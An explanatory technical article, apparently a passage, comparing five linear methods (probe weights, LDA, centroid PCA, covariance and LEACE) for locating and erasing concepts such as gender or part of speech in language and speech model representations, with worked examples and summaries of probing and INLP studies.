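# Linear estimators of concept subspaces in language and speech models: probing, LDA, centroid PCA, covariance and LEACE

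## What it means to locate a concept in a model's representations

A linear estimator of a concept subspace is a statistical procedure for finding where a neural network represents a human category, such as part of speech or speaker identity. It takes the vectors that the network produces for a collection of words or sounds, along with a label for each, and returns one or more directions in the vector space. Researchers who study text and speech models have used five such estimators. One takes the weights of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the labels from the vectors, which is usually a multinomial logistic regression (MLR). The others are linear discriminant analysis (LDA), principal component analysis of the class averages (centroid PCA, or CPCA), the covariance between vectors and labels (COV), and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). The five come from separate research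 communities with different aims. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) found no earlier work that compared them directly, and ran all five on the same data in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*.

### What one vector stands for

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for an input is that input's representation at that layer, and it has the same length for every input. In the base versions of BERT, a text model, and HuBERT, a speech model, the list has 768 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 768 axes.

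Early word vectors gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a lender. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, in which the vector for a token (a word or a piece of a word) depends on the whole sentence. ELMo produces three vectors per token, one from an input layer that depends only on the spelling and two from the recurrent layers above it. BERT and later text models also produce one vector per token at each layer. Studies that need one vector for a whole passage can use BERT's vector for a special marker placed before the text, as Naowarat and colleagues do with short biographies.

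Speech has no such ready-made units. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) point out in *HuBERT* that a recording has no dictionary of sounds and no marks showing where one sound ends and the next begins. Speech models therefore produce vectors at a fixed rate, one per short frame of audio. HuBERT produces one every 20 milliseconds, so a vowel that lasts a tenth of a second spans five vectors. Researchers label each frame with a phone (a single speech sound, like the *s* in "sun") using software that lines up the transcript with the audio.

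The ten models below recur in the studies of concept subspaces.

| Model | Training task | What one vector stands for |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | predict the next and the previous token | a token in its sentence |
| BERT | fill in hidden tokens | a token in its context, or a passage |
| XLM-R | fill in hidden tokens, in about 100 languages | a token in its context |
| Gemma (Google) | predict the next token | a token and the text before it |
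| LLaMA (Meta) | predict the next token | a token and the text before it |
| APC | predict an audio frame a few steps ahead | a frame and the audio before it |
| CPC | pick the true upcoming audio from among decoys | a frame and the audio before it |
| wav2vec 2.0 | pick the true content of a hidden frame from among decoys | a frame in its context |
| HuBERT | predict the cluster label of a hidden frame | a frame in its context |
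| WavLM | HuBERT's task, with noise or a second voice mixed in | a frame in its context |

None of these tasks uses labels for gender, phone or speaker. For HuBERT, Hsu and colleagues sorted frames into 100 clusters by acoustic similarity, hid stretches of the audio, and trained the network to predict the clusters of the hidden frames. They then repeated the training with 500 clusters computed from the network's own vectors. Any orderly arrangement of phones in the network's vectors is therefore a by-product of prediction.

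The choice of layer matters too. Peters and colleagues found that ELMo's lower recurrent layer worked better for part-of-speech tagging and its upper layer for distinguishing word senses. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that in larger language models, sentiment and political perspective are easiest to predict from the middle layers. They argue that a claim about where a concept lies is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. One of their examples is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers kept the same vectors but relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent.

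### Directions, averages and subspaces

A small invented case is enough to fix the vocabulary. Suppose that a model represents each of four biographies by just two numbers.

| Biography | Gender | First number | Second number | First minus second | First plus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | woman | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | woman | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| C | man | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | man | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 |

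A *concept* is a set of labels that an input can have. Here the concept is gender, which has two labels. In the studies it may be 28 professions, 39 phones or 40 speakers. A *class average*, or centroid, is the mean of all the representations that share a label. Here the class averages are (3, 2) for the women and (1, 2) for the men.

A *direction* in the space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers change. The direction from the men's average to the women's runs along the first axis, because the averages differ by 2 in the first number and are equal in the second. The best-known directions come from word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" roughly equals the step from "king" to "queen". Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of such analogies on an early benchmark but fewer than 30 percent on a larger one.

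*Covariance* measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the table, the first number tends to be higher for women, so it has a positive covariance with the label "woman", while the second number has zero covariance with it. The two numbers also covary with each other, because within each gender the biography with the larger first number has the larger second number.

A *subspace* is the set of all sums of multiples of some chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin and two give a plane. A single direction may be enough for a concept with two labels, but the averages of 28 professions can differ along as many as 27 directions. *Projection* onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies inside it. For example, projecting biography B onto the first axis takes it from (4, 3) to (4, 0). The dropped part, here (0, 3), lies in the *complement*. An orthogonal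 projection drops a part at right angles to the part it keeps, while LEACE generally uses an oblique projection, which drops a part at some other angle.

All five estimators assume that some linear subspace contains all of a model's information about a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) calls this the linear subspace hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an exception in small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence. These networks mark a token's position by the magnitude of its vector, so the positions do not have separate subspaces, although they do in larger networks of the same type.

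### When the directions are the product

Researchers estimate a concept subspace to find the directions in a model's representations that correspond to the concept, using examples whose labels they already know. In ordinary classification, the goal is to predict the labels of new examples. Someone who trains a classifier to sort biographies by gender, for instance, can check its accuracy on new biographies and doesn't need to know which weights produced the predictions.

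The two aims can require different directions, even in the four-line table. The averages differ along the first axis, but the first number alone does not separate the genders, since A and D both have a 2. Subtracting the second number from the first separates them perfectly because it cancels the variation that both genders share. The best classifier therefore points in a different direction from the line between the averages. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the vector that stands for a feature in the model's space a representation vector, and the vector that recovers the feature from that space a probe vector. In its example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, but each probe vector still isolates its feature perfectly because it is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector.

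Which arrow a researcher should want depends on what the directions are for, and the studies have used them for four purposes.

- *Description*: how the labels of a concept lie relative to one another, or how many dimensions they take up. A study might ask whether the different kinds of noun lie close together inside a larger region for nouns.
- *Removal*: taking a concept out of the representations, for example so that a program that guesses professions from biographies cannot rely on gender.
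- *Comparison*: whether two concepts occupy separate directions. If phones and speakers do, one could strip the voice from a recording's vectors and keep the speech sounds.
- *Steering*: changing what the model does by altering its representations. Adding a male-to-female direction at the right point should make "queen" a likelier next word than "king".

Steering requires evidence that the model uses a representation, which the other purposes do not. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims about the *formation* of a representation from claims about its *use*. A probe that predicts gender from the vectors supports a claim about formation, because it shows that a linear classifier can extract the information. It doesn't show whether the model's later layers use that information to compute the output. To test that, a researcher has to change the representation along the gender direction and check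 that the output changes accordingly, which may not happen even if the probe predicts gender well.

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Removal and comparison both require a way to score a subspace, and Naowarat and colleagues propose four measures. In one case, they use short biographies labeled by gender (two labels) and profession (28 labels), with a BERT vector for each biography. They estimate a gender subspace on one part of the data and project the vectors onto it and onto its complement. They then train gender and profession probes in each of the two spaces on a second part of the data, and score the probes on a third.

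| Measure of the gender subspace | What the probe predicts | Where it looks | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | gender | inside the subspace | high accuracy |
| Leakage | gender | in the complement | low accuracy |
| Purity | profession | inside the subspace | high error rate |
| Interference | profession | in the complement | low error rate |

Retention and leakage together show whether the subspace *contains* the concept, meaning that gender lies inside it and nowhere else. Purity and interference show whether the subspace is *disentangled* from a second concept. Researchers who study concept removal have long measured leakage under the name "guardedness" and interference under the name "collateral damage", but they have seldom measured retention or purity.

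Each score needs an upper and a lower reference point. The upper one is the accuracy of a probe on the full vectors, because no subspace can hold more linearly decodable information than they do. The lower one is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In the biographies, that guess is right about gender 53.5 percent of the time, so the ideal leakage is 53.5 percent, not zero. Always guessing the most common profession is wrong 70 percent of the time, so a gender subspace with a purity of 70 percent gives no information about profession. If a probe does badly even on the full vectors, low leakage is easy to achieve and is little evidence of the estimator's quality. The probes in these experiments are linear, so gender information that only a more flexible classifier could detect would not count as leakage.

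Purity and interference depend on which of the two concepts supplies the subspace. A gender subspace is a single line, and 28 professions will hardly ever separate along one line, so it scores well on purity almost regardless of how the model arranges the two concepts. A profession subspace has many more dimensions and can capture gender much more easily. Studies therefore have to test both directions, because finding that the gender subspace is disentangled from profession does not show that the profession subspace is disentangled from gender.

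Retention is the measure closest to ordinary probing and the easiest to overinterpret. High retention shows that the subspace is sufficient for predicting the concept, but not that the concept lies only there, because a model can encode the same information more than once. In the invented table, "first minus second" classifies every biography correctly, which is perfect retention. Yet a cut-off on its complement, "first plus second", still gets three of the four right, where a constant guess gets two. The first axis alone classifies only three of the four correctly, but its complement, the second number, takes the same values for women as for men and so gives no information about gender. Removing the first axis therefore removes the concept more completely than removing "first minus second", even though the first axis is the less accurate classifier.

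The same thing happens on a larger scale in BERT's vectors, where the gender subspace from a logistic-regression probe had 99.3 percent retention and 98.7 percent leakage. LEACE produced a different subspace with equal retention and far less leakage. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may have several high-retention subspaces, and that a description of one subspace's geometry may not hold for the others. They recommend checking leakage as well as retention before drawing conclusions about a concept's structure from any one subspace, which most of the descriptive studies did not do.

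## What the five estimators compute

The five estimators start from the same vectors and labels and differ mainly in how they treat variation unrelated to the concept. COV and CPCA use only the class averages. MLR and LDA also use how the vectors' components vary together within each class. LEACE uses both kinds of information, one to read the concept and the other to remove it.

### An example with two numbers

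Suppose a model represents each input by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the inputs fall into two equally common classes, "plus" and "minus". Each class has a Gaussian distribution, centred at (1, 0) for plus and (−1, 0) for minus. Within each class, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The estimators need the following quantities, where square brackets list a matrix row by row.

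| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| pₖ | share of inputs with label k | ½ and ½ |
| μₖ | average of class k | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) |
| μ | overall mean | (0, 0) |
| M | matrix with the columns μₖ − μ | columns (1, 0) and (−1, 0) |
| V | covariance within the classes | [[2, 1], [1, 1]] |
| B | covariance of the class averages around μ | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] |
| S | total covariance, equal to V + B | [[3, 1], [1, 1]] |
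| C | covariance between vectors and one-hot labels | columns (½, 0) and (−½, 0) |

For a concept with K classes, a one-hot label is a list of K numbers with a 1 in the position of the input's class and 0s elsewhere. In the example, "plus" becomes (1, 0) and "minus" becomes (0, 1).

Several formulas below multiply a direction by S⁻¹, the inverse of S. This shrinks the parts of the direction along which the vectors vary a lot and enlarges those along which they vary little. Here S⁻¹ is [[½, −½], [−½, 1½]], so it turns (1, 0) into (½, −½), which lies on the same line as (1, −1).

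### Five formulas

The definitions in this part are those of Naowarat and colleagues, with the symbols changed to match the table.

**MLR** gives each class a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ, and makes the probability of class k proportional to exp(wₖ·x + bₖ). Training adjusts the weights iteratively to make the correct labels as probable as possible, because the solution has no closed form. The estimated subspace is the span of the weight vectors. With unlimited data from the example, the log-odds in favour of "plus" would be 2(x₁ − x₂), so the direction is (1, −1).

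**LDA** finds the direction v that maximizes the ratio of variance between the classes to variance within them, vᵀBv / vᵀVv. (ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix or vector.) The ratio is 1/2 for the first axis, and 0 for the second because the class averages do not differ in x₂. The direction (1, −1) has the maximum ratio, 1. With more than two classes, LDA returns several directions, the eigenvectors of V⁻¹B, which are the directions that this matrix stretches without turning.

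**CPCA** applies principal component analysis to the K class averages instead of the individual vectors. The first component is the direction in which the averages spread out the most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the example, the two averages differ only in x₁, so the single component is (1, 0).

**COV** computes C and takes the span of its columns. In the example, both columns are multiples of (1, 0), so COV returns the same direction as CPCA.

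**LEACE** also starts from C, but it first *whitens* the vectors. Whitening multiplies them by a matrix R such that all the new coordinates have variance 1 and none covaries with another. Applying R twice has the same effect as applying S⁻¹. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *LEACE*, give the formula

r(x) = x − R⁻¹QR(x − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of RC, the whitened version of C. Read from the right, the formula subtracts the overall mean, whitens the vector, keeps the part that correlates with the labels, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original vector. The estimated subspace consists of everything that the projection P = R⁻¹QR can produce.

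### Two subspaces behind the formulas

Apart from MLR, these formulas involve only two subspaces, and MLR approaches one of them under certain conditions. We derived the results below from the published formulas. Two papers have already proved parts of the derivation, and we name them at those steps.

COV and CPCA find the same subspace, provided CPCA keeps every component. The covariance between the vectors and the k-th label is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The k-th label is 1 for a share pₖ of the inputs and 0 for the rest, so the first term is pₖμₖ and the second is pₖμ. Column k of C is therefore pₖ(μₖ − μ), an identity that Belrose and colleagues prove as part of a theorem. Each column of C is a column of M multiplied by a positive number, so the two matrices have the same span. PCA on the centred averages, with every component kept, also returns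 that span. The directions in span(M) are the *mean-difference directions*. At most K − 1 of them are linearly independent, because the columns of C add up to zero.

LDA gives a different subspace, span(V⁻¹M). Each LDA direction v satisfies V⁻¹Bv = λv for some nonzero λ. The matrix B is built from the class averages alone, so Bv lies in span(M), and v is therefore V⁻¹ times a vector in span(M). Counting dimensions shows that the LDA directions span all of this subspace.

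Replacing V with the total covariance S gives the same subspace. If v = V⁻¹m for some m in span(M), then Sv = Vv + Bv = m + Bv. Both terms lie in span(M), so v is also S⁻¹ times a vector in span(M). Since span(V⁻¹M) and span(S⁻¹M) have the same dimension, they are equal. In the example, V⁻¹ maps (1, 0) to (1, −1) and S⁻¹ maps it to (½, −½), which is on the same line. The directions in this subspace, span(S⁻¹M), are called the *discriminant directions*.

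The version with S also works in some cases where V has no inverse. In the four biographies from the first section, for example, "first minus second" does not vary among people of the same gender, so V has no inverse. S does have one, and S⁻¹M gives (1, −1), the direction that separated the genders perfectly.

MLR recovers the discriminant directions when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. The log-odds of class k against class j then depend on x only through (μₖ − μⱼ)ᵀV⁻¹x, so the difference between the MLR weight vectors, wₖ − wⱼ, approaches V⁻¹(μₖ − μⱼ) as the amount of data grows. Only these differences affect the predictions, since adding the same vector to every wₖ leaves the predictions unchanged.

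That leaves LEACE. An orthogonal projection onto the span of a matrix A has the standard form A(AᵀA)⁺Aᵀ, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute that exists even when the ordinary inverse does not. Putting RC in place of A, and using the fact that R applied twice is S⁻¹, turns P = R⁻¹QR into

P = C(CᵀS⁻¹C)⁺CᵀS⁻¹.

The right-hand end of this formula, CᵀS⁻¹, is the only part applied directly to the input. It measures the concept along the discriminant directions, which are the columns of S⁻¹C. The left-hand end, C, builds the vector that LEACE subtracts, so the removal is along the mean-difference directions. These two sets of directions are generally not parallel, which is why the projection is oblique.

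In the example, we can replace C with c = (1, 0) because the second column of C adds nothing. Then cᵀS⁻¹ is (½, −½) and cᵀS⁻¹c is ½. Dividing the first by the second gives the reading direction (1, −1), so P is [[1, −1], [0, 0]]. P maps an input (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, 0), and subtracting this from the input leaves (x₂, x₂).

### Why the classifier subtracts a number that carries no information

In the example, x₂ alone gives no information about the class. Its mean and variance are the same in both classes, so a classifier that uses only x₂ has 50 percent accuracy. Yet the best classifier gives x₂ a negative weight, as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁.

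To see why, one can write x₁ as a sum of three parts:

x₁ = y + x₂ + e.

Here y is +1 for the plus class and −1 for the minus class, and e is random noise with variance 1 that is unrelated to both y and x₂. This sum reproduces the covariances of the example, since within a class x₁ has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and covariance 1 with x₂. So x₁ contains the class signal and two equally strong sources of noise, x₂ and e. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves y + e.

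Subtracting x₂ improves accuracy because it leaves less noise. With x₁ − x₂, the classifier misclassifies a plus as a minus only when e is below −1, which happens 15.9 percent of the time, so its accuracy is 84.1 percent. With x₁ alone, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1, and the accuracy is 76.0 percent. No classifier that uses both x₁ and x₂ can do better than 84.1 percent here, because the log-odds depend only on x₁ − x₂.

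Neuroscientists encountered this problem years before researchers applied probes to language models. Brain recordings come from many channels at once (electrodes on the scalp, or small volumes in a scan). Researchers commonly trained a classifier on these channels and assumed that those with large weights were involved in the mental activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that this assumption can be badly wrong. A surgeon who relied on it to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one channel picks up the signal of interest along with a heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so the two weights are equally large even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

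The sign of the weight also doesn't reveal which channel is uninformative. In another of their examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the channels have a negative covariance. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel, which has no class information, gets a positive weight twice as large as the first channel's. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

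Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector an *extraction filter*, which describes how to get a signal out of the data. They contrast it with the *activation pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal is present in each channel. For a single weight vector w, their conversion from one to the other is

a = Sw / Var(w·x).

In the example with two Gaussian clouds, S turns (1, −1) into (2, 0), and the variance of x₁ − x₂ is 2, so the activation pattern is (1, 0). The conversion takes the discriminant direction back to the mean-difference direction. The same happens for any classifier fitted by least squares, including two-class LDA, because its weights equal S⁻¹ times the covariance between the data and the labels. Multiplying by S cancels the S⁻¹ and leaves that covariance, which is what COV computes. Haufe and colleagues add that the result is no longer exact for classifiers with a penalty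 on the weights or a different loss function. It therefore holds only approximately for MLR.

They also compared filters and patterns on 100 simulated datasets where they knew the right answer. Each dataset had 1,000 measurements at 64 channels and was 10 percent signal of interest, 60 percent distracting signal and 30 percent noise. The activation patterns reproduced the layout of the signal well, but the classifier weights did not and were less stable from dataset to dataset. A penalty that pushes most weights to zero does not fix this, because a filter with few non-zero weights may extract a signal that is present in many channels.

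By the same argument, the geometry of probe weights for concept subspaces depends partly on unrelated variation. Suppose the vectors in the example also carry an unrelated concept with two labels, whose class averages differ only along the second axis. The mean-difference directions of the two concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Their discriminant directions are S⁻¹ times these, or (1, −1) and (−1, 3) up to scale, and these lines meet at about 27 degrees. Two researchers could therefore correctly analyse the same data and report different results, one that the concepts occupy perpendicular directions and the other that the directions nearly coincide.

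The mean-difference directions can still reflect other properties that correlate with the concept. If nurses in a set of biographies are mostly women and surgeons mostly men, the average vectors of the two genders will differ partly because of profession. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that the activation pattern of one brain process also highlights the channels of any other process that correlates with it. They object to reading classifier weights because these can also highlight channels with no statistical relation to the process.

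### What each removal leaves behind

As with the four biographies, the direction that classifies best is a poor one to remove. The orthogonal projection that removes (1, −1) from the example keeps only the part of each vector along (1, 1), which is equivalent to keeping the sum x₁ + x₂. This sum averages 1 in the plus class and −1 in the minus class, and its variance within a class is 2 + 1 + 2·1 = 5. A new probe is therefore less accurate than the original but can still classify 67.3 percent of the inputs correctly.

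Removing (1, 0) leaves only x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so any probe's accuracy falls to 50 percent. LEACE leaves (x₂, x₂), which contains the same information.

Belrose and colleagues prove the general rule that a linear change P to the vectors prevents every linear classifier from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if PC is zero. PC is the covariance between the changed vectors and the labels, and when it is zero, all the classes have the same average. Any linear score then has the same average in every class, so a classifier built on such scores does no better than a constant guess. P therefore has to remove the mean-difference directions, however well or badly they classify. An orthogonal projection that removes only the discriminant directions satisfies this rule when they span the same subspace as the mean-difference directions,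 which happens if the numbers in the vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

The rule determines what must be removed but not how the removal changes other parts of the vector, and COV and LEACE differ in this. COV sets x₁ to zero, which changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 3, the total variance of x₁. LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂. Since x₁ equals y + x₂ + e, this deletes only y + e and keeps the part of x₁ that can be predicted from x₂. The average squared change is the total variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 3 + 1 − 2·1 = 2. Belrose and colleagues prove that, in general, no other linear change that removes the concept completely has a smaller average squared change than LEACE.

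| Estimator | Number it reads | Direction it removes | Accuracy inside the subspace | Accuracy after removal | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, LDA | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | 84.1% | 67.3% | 1 |
| COV, centred CPCA | x₁ | (1, 0) | 76.0% | 50% | 3 |
| LEACE | x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 50% | 2 |

The two accuracy columns show the retention and leakage of each subspace. COV and LEACE return the same line in the plane, but their retention differs because they project onto it at different angles. Orthogonal projection onto the first axis gives x₁, including its noise, while LEACE's oblique projection gives x₁ − x₂. MLR and LDA change the vectors least, but only because they don't fully remove the concept.

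These equalities hold whatever the particular numbers are. A linear probe inside the LEACE subspace can use the same combinations of the original coordinates as one inside the LDA subspace. After either COV or LEACE removes the concept, a linear probe can use only the combinations whose average is the same in every class. LEACE should therefore match LDA on retention and purity, and COV on leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues measured results close to this on BERT and HuBERT.

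### Where the equalities hold and where they break down

For COV, centred CPCA, LDA and LEACE, the derivation uses only averages and covariances, so it holds for any data distribution. The claim about MLR is weaker because it assumes Gaussian classes with equal covariance, which are rare in real data. MLR is also more sensitive to inputs near class boundaries, while LDA treats all inputs equally when computing the covariance matrix. MLR's weights may therefore lie outside the span of the discriminant directions, even with unlimited data.

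The equalities also require an estimator to keep all of its directions. Researchers often want fewer, and the subspace then depends on how the estimator ranks its directions. CPCA counts every class equally, while COV multiplies each class by its frequency, so the first few directions of COV lean towards differences that involve common classes. LDA ranks its directions by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. A study that keeps ten of the 27 directions for the professions may get three different subspaces from CPCA, COV and LDA, even though CPCA and COV would give the same subspace if it kept all 27.

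PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean, but the CPCA formula that Naowarat and colleagues give in their 2026 comparison takes the span of the class averages without this step. The span therefore includes the overall mean μ, which is a weighted sum of the class averages, as well as the mean-difference directions. This makes no difference in the example above, where the overall mean is zero.

Centring matters for the four biographies. Centred CPCA returns only the first axis, but the uncentred averages, (3, 2) and (1, 2), point in different directions and span the whole plane, so removing that span would delete everything the vectors contain. Removing one extra direction from a BERT vector, which has 768 numbers, loses far less. Even so, without centring a gender subspace grows from one dimension to two, and the extra dimension need not be related to gender.

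All of these quantities also have to be estimated from a sample. The covariance matrix of 768-dimensional vectors has 295,296 distinct entries, and errors in it affect S⁻¹ most along directions in which the vectors vary little, because S⁻¹ enlarges those directions. Class averages also differ slightly between samples, so LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the data used to fit it, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

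Classes with equal averages can still have different distributions. In the example, COV or LEACE removal makes the two classes identical because their clouds already had the same shape. A non-linear classifier could still distinguish two classes with equal averages but different spreads. He and colleagues point out that even a linear score may tend to rank members of one class above those of the other, although a linear probe trained to the optimum on the fitting data would give every input the same score.

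## Probing classifiers: mapping and removing the subspaces they find

Most probing studies train a classifier only to measure how accurately it predicts a concept, and don't use its weights. Fewer use the weights, or a projection trained together with the probe, to estimate the concept's subspace. Some of these studies use the estimate to describe how a model arranges grammatical categories. Others remove the estimated subspace from the model's representations, either to stop a program from relying on gender or to find out whether a model relies on part of speech. All of these estimates have the weakness shown in the example with two numbers, where the best classifier put half its weight on a number that carried no information about the class.

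### How few dimensions are enough

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measure how many dimensions a grammatical category takes up in ELMo and BERT representations. A matrix reduces the 768 numbers of a BERT vector (or the 1,024 of an ELMo vector) to d numbers, and the probe receives only those. Training adjusts the matrix and the probe together, so the matrix learns to keep the d-dimensional part of the vector that best predicts the labels.

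Gradient descent cannot find the smallest d, because d must be a whole number. Hernandez and Andreas therefore trained a separate probe for every d from 1 to 32, and then for 64, 128 and so on. For each layer, they took the smallest d whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best probe's on that layer.

They did this for three tasks on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed English sentences. In the first, the probe predicts which of 45 parts of speech a word has. In the second, it predicts which of 45 grammatical relations, such as subject or object, links a given pair of words. In the third, it finds the word that a given word depends on. Each task had a control version with arbitrary labels, such as a random relation for each pair of words. A probe can solve the first two controls only by recognising the words themselves.

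| Layer | Part of speech | Control | Relation label | Control | Relation partner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo 1 | 93% in 5 | 88% in 256 | 93% in 3 | 40% in 512 | 84% in 13 | 82% in 17 |
| BERT 1 | 84% in 5 | 80% in 128 | 88% in 6 | 43% in 256 | 71% in 17 | 80% in 9 |
| BERT 12 | 85% in 10 | 68% in 256 | 88% in 6 | 20% in 24 | 76% in 20 | 65% in 11 |

The table gives the accuracy and the number of dimensions. Across all the layers Hernandez and Andreas tested, part of speech needed 4 to 10 dimensions and relation labels 3 to 6. The controls usually needed far more, so the small numbers are not a general property of the vectors. Training also matters, since the part-of-speech probe on layer 1 of a BERT with random weights needed 14 dimensions instead of 5 and was less accurate. The third task is an exception, because its control needed about as few dimensions as the real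 task. They suspect that this control was too easy because it has only three labels.

The dimension count is relative to the accuracy each layer can achieve and to a tolerance of five points that the researchers chose, so a low count does not always mean a tidier representation. BERT's input layer, which does not yet take context into account, needed only four dimensions for part of speech but reached 81 percent accuracy, while layer 8 needed seven and reached 88 percent.

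The main probe in this study is also nonlinear. It applies a linear projection followed by a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can separate classes that no straight boundary separates. Hernandez and Andreas chose it to find out whether a subspace contains the information in any form. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with a linear probe of the MLR kind at the same numbers of dimensions. The two probes never differed by more than one point on part of speech, but the linear probe was one to four points worse on relation labels and two to ten points worse on relation partners. The study therefore fits under MLR only loosely, although the difference hardly matters for part of speech.

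Hernandez and Andreas then tested whether the subspaces are nested. They projected the vectors onto a part-of-speech subspace of at most ten dimensions. Inside it, they looked for a smaller subspace that tells singular, plural and proper nouns apart with at least 95 percent accuracy, and inside that one, for a subspace that tells apart only the proper nouns. They did the same for verbs and present-tense verbs. Many layers had such a hierarchy, and in those layers the noun and verb subspaces had roughly half as many dimensions as the subspace that contained them. But in BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4, they found no low-dimensional noun subspace inside the part-of-speech subspace.

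When Hernandez and Andreas restricted the probe to a subset of the 768 neurons in BERT's representation, the probe stayed within the tolerance only when they kept more than half of them. They removed neurons greedily, one at a time, so a better search might find a smaller set. Still, the gap between ten directions and several hundred neurons is large enough to explain why these studies look for directions rather than individual neurons.

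To test whether BERT uses the subspaces, they removed two of them from its final layer, a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of verb and a four-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of noun. They then gave BERT sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", with either the subject or the main verb hidden. The plural noun "senators" is a distractor, because the subject is singular. Removing the noun subspace reduced the advantage of the correct subject ("author") over the incorrect one ("authors"), and had little effect on the choice of verb. Removing the verb subspace reduced the advantage of the correct verb, and had little effect on the choice of subject.

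Both deletions had narrow effects: removing the noun subspace lowered the total probability BERT gave to nouns in the subject position only from 0.85 to 0.82, and removing the verb subspace lowered the probability of a verb in the verb position only from 0.54 to 0.50. Each deletion also serves as a control for the other, since general damage to the vectors would have affected both subjects and verbs. The experiment was small, with three sets of 13 sentences in four variants each, but it is evidence that BERT uses these subspaces, and not just that a probe can decode information from them.

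The experiment does not show whether the rest of the vector also contains the same distinctions. Hernandez and Andreas searched for one subspace that is sufficient to predict the labels, which is high retention, and did not try to find every direction that predicts them. Their dimension counts therefore measure how few dimensions a probe needs, but not leakage.

### Why one projection does not remove a concept

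Leakage is the main concern when deleting a concept, because a second copy outside the deleted subspace would remain. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the deletion until a linear classifier can no longer find the concept.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, which consists of all vectors at right angles to its weights. The classifier's weights now give the same score to every input.
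3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and repeat, until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new set of weights is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. For a concept with two labels, each round therefore removes exactly one dimension from the representation.

Ravfogel and colleagues say INLP needs several rounds because many directions can each capture part of a concept. In the example with two numbers, a new classifier still did better than chance after the first classifier's direction was removed, so INLP would run a second round. That round would remove the one remaining direction and leave nothing, whereas removing only the first axis would keep x₂.

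Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male-leaning from the female-leaning words perfectly, as expected, because the labels came from a direction in the same space. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3 percent.

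They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the differences between "woman" and "man" or "her" and "his". Accuracy at predicting gender fell to 54.4 percent with INLP, but only to 80.7 percent with the hand-picked directions, so the probe evidently finds gender cues that a person would not think of. After INLP, the vectors remained useful for other purposes, and their correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

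After the deletion, a small neural network still recovered the gender label from the projected vectors with 85 percent accuracy. Profession words also kept many of their old neighbours. Across professions, the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that had originally leaned towards one gender still correlated with the word's own original leaning, at 0.734 compared with 0.852 before the deletion. A word like "chemist" can stay close to other science words that used to lean male, even when the gender direction is gone.

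The second test used 393,423 biographies covering 28 professions, the same kind of data as in the four-measure framework of Naowarat and colleagues. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted a classifier that predicts profession and treats women and men alike. They measured unequal treatment by the gap in true positive rates. For nurses, this is the difference between the share of female nurses and the share of male nurses that the classifier recognises as nurses. They combined the gaps for all professions by taking their root mean square.

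| Representation of the biography | Profession accuracy before | After INLP | Gap before | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Sum of word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

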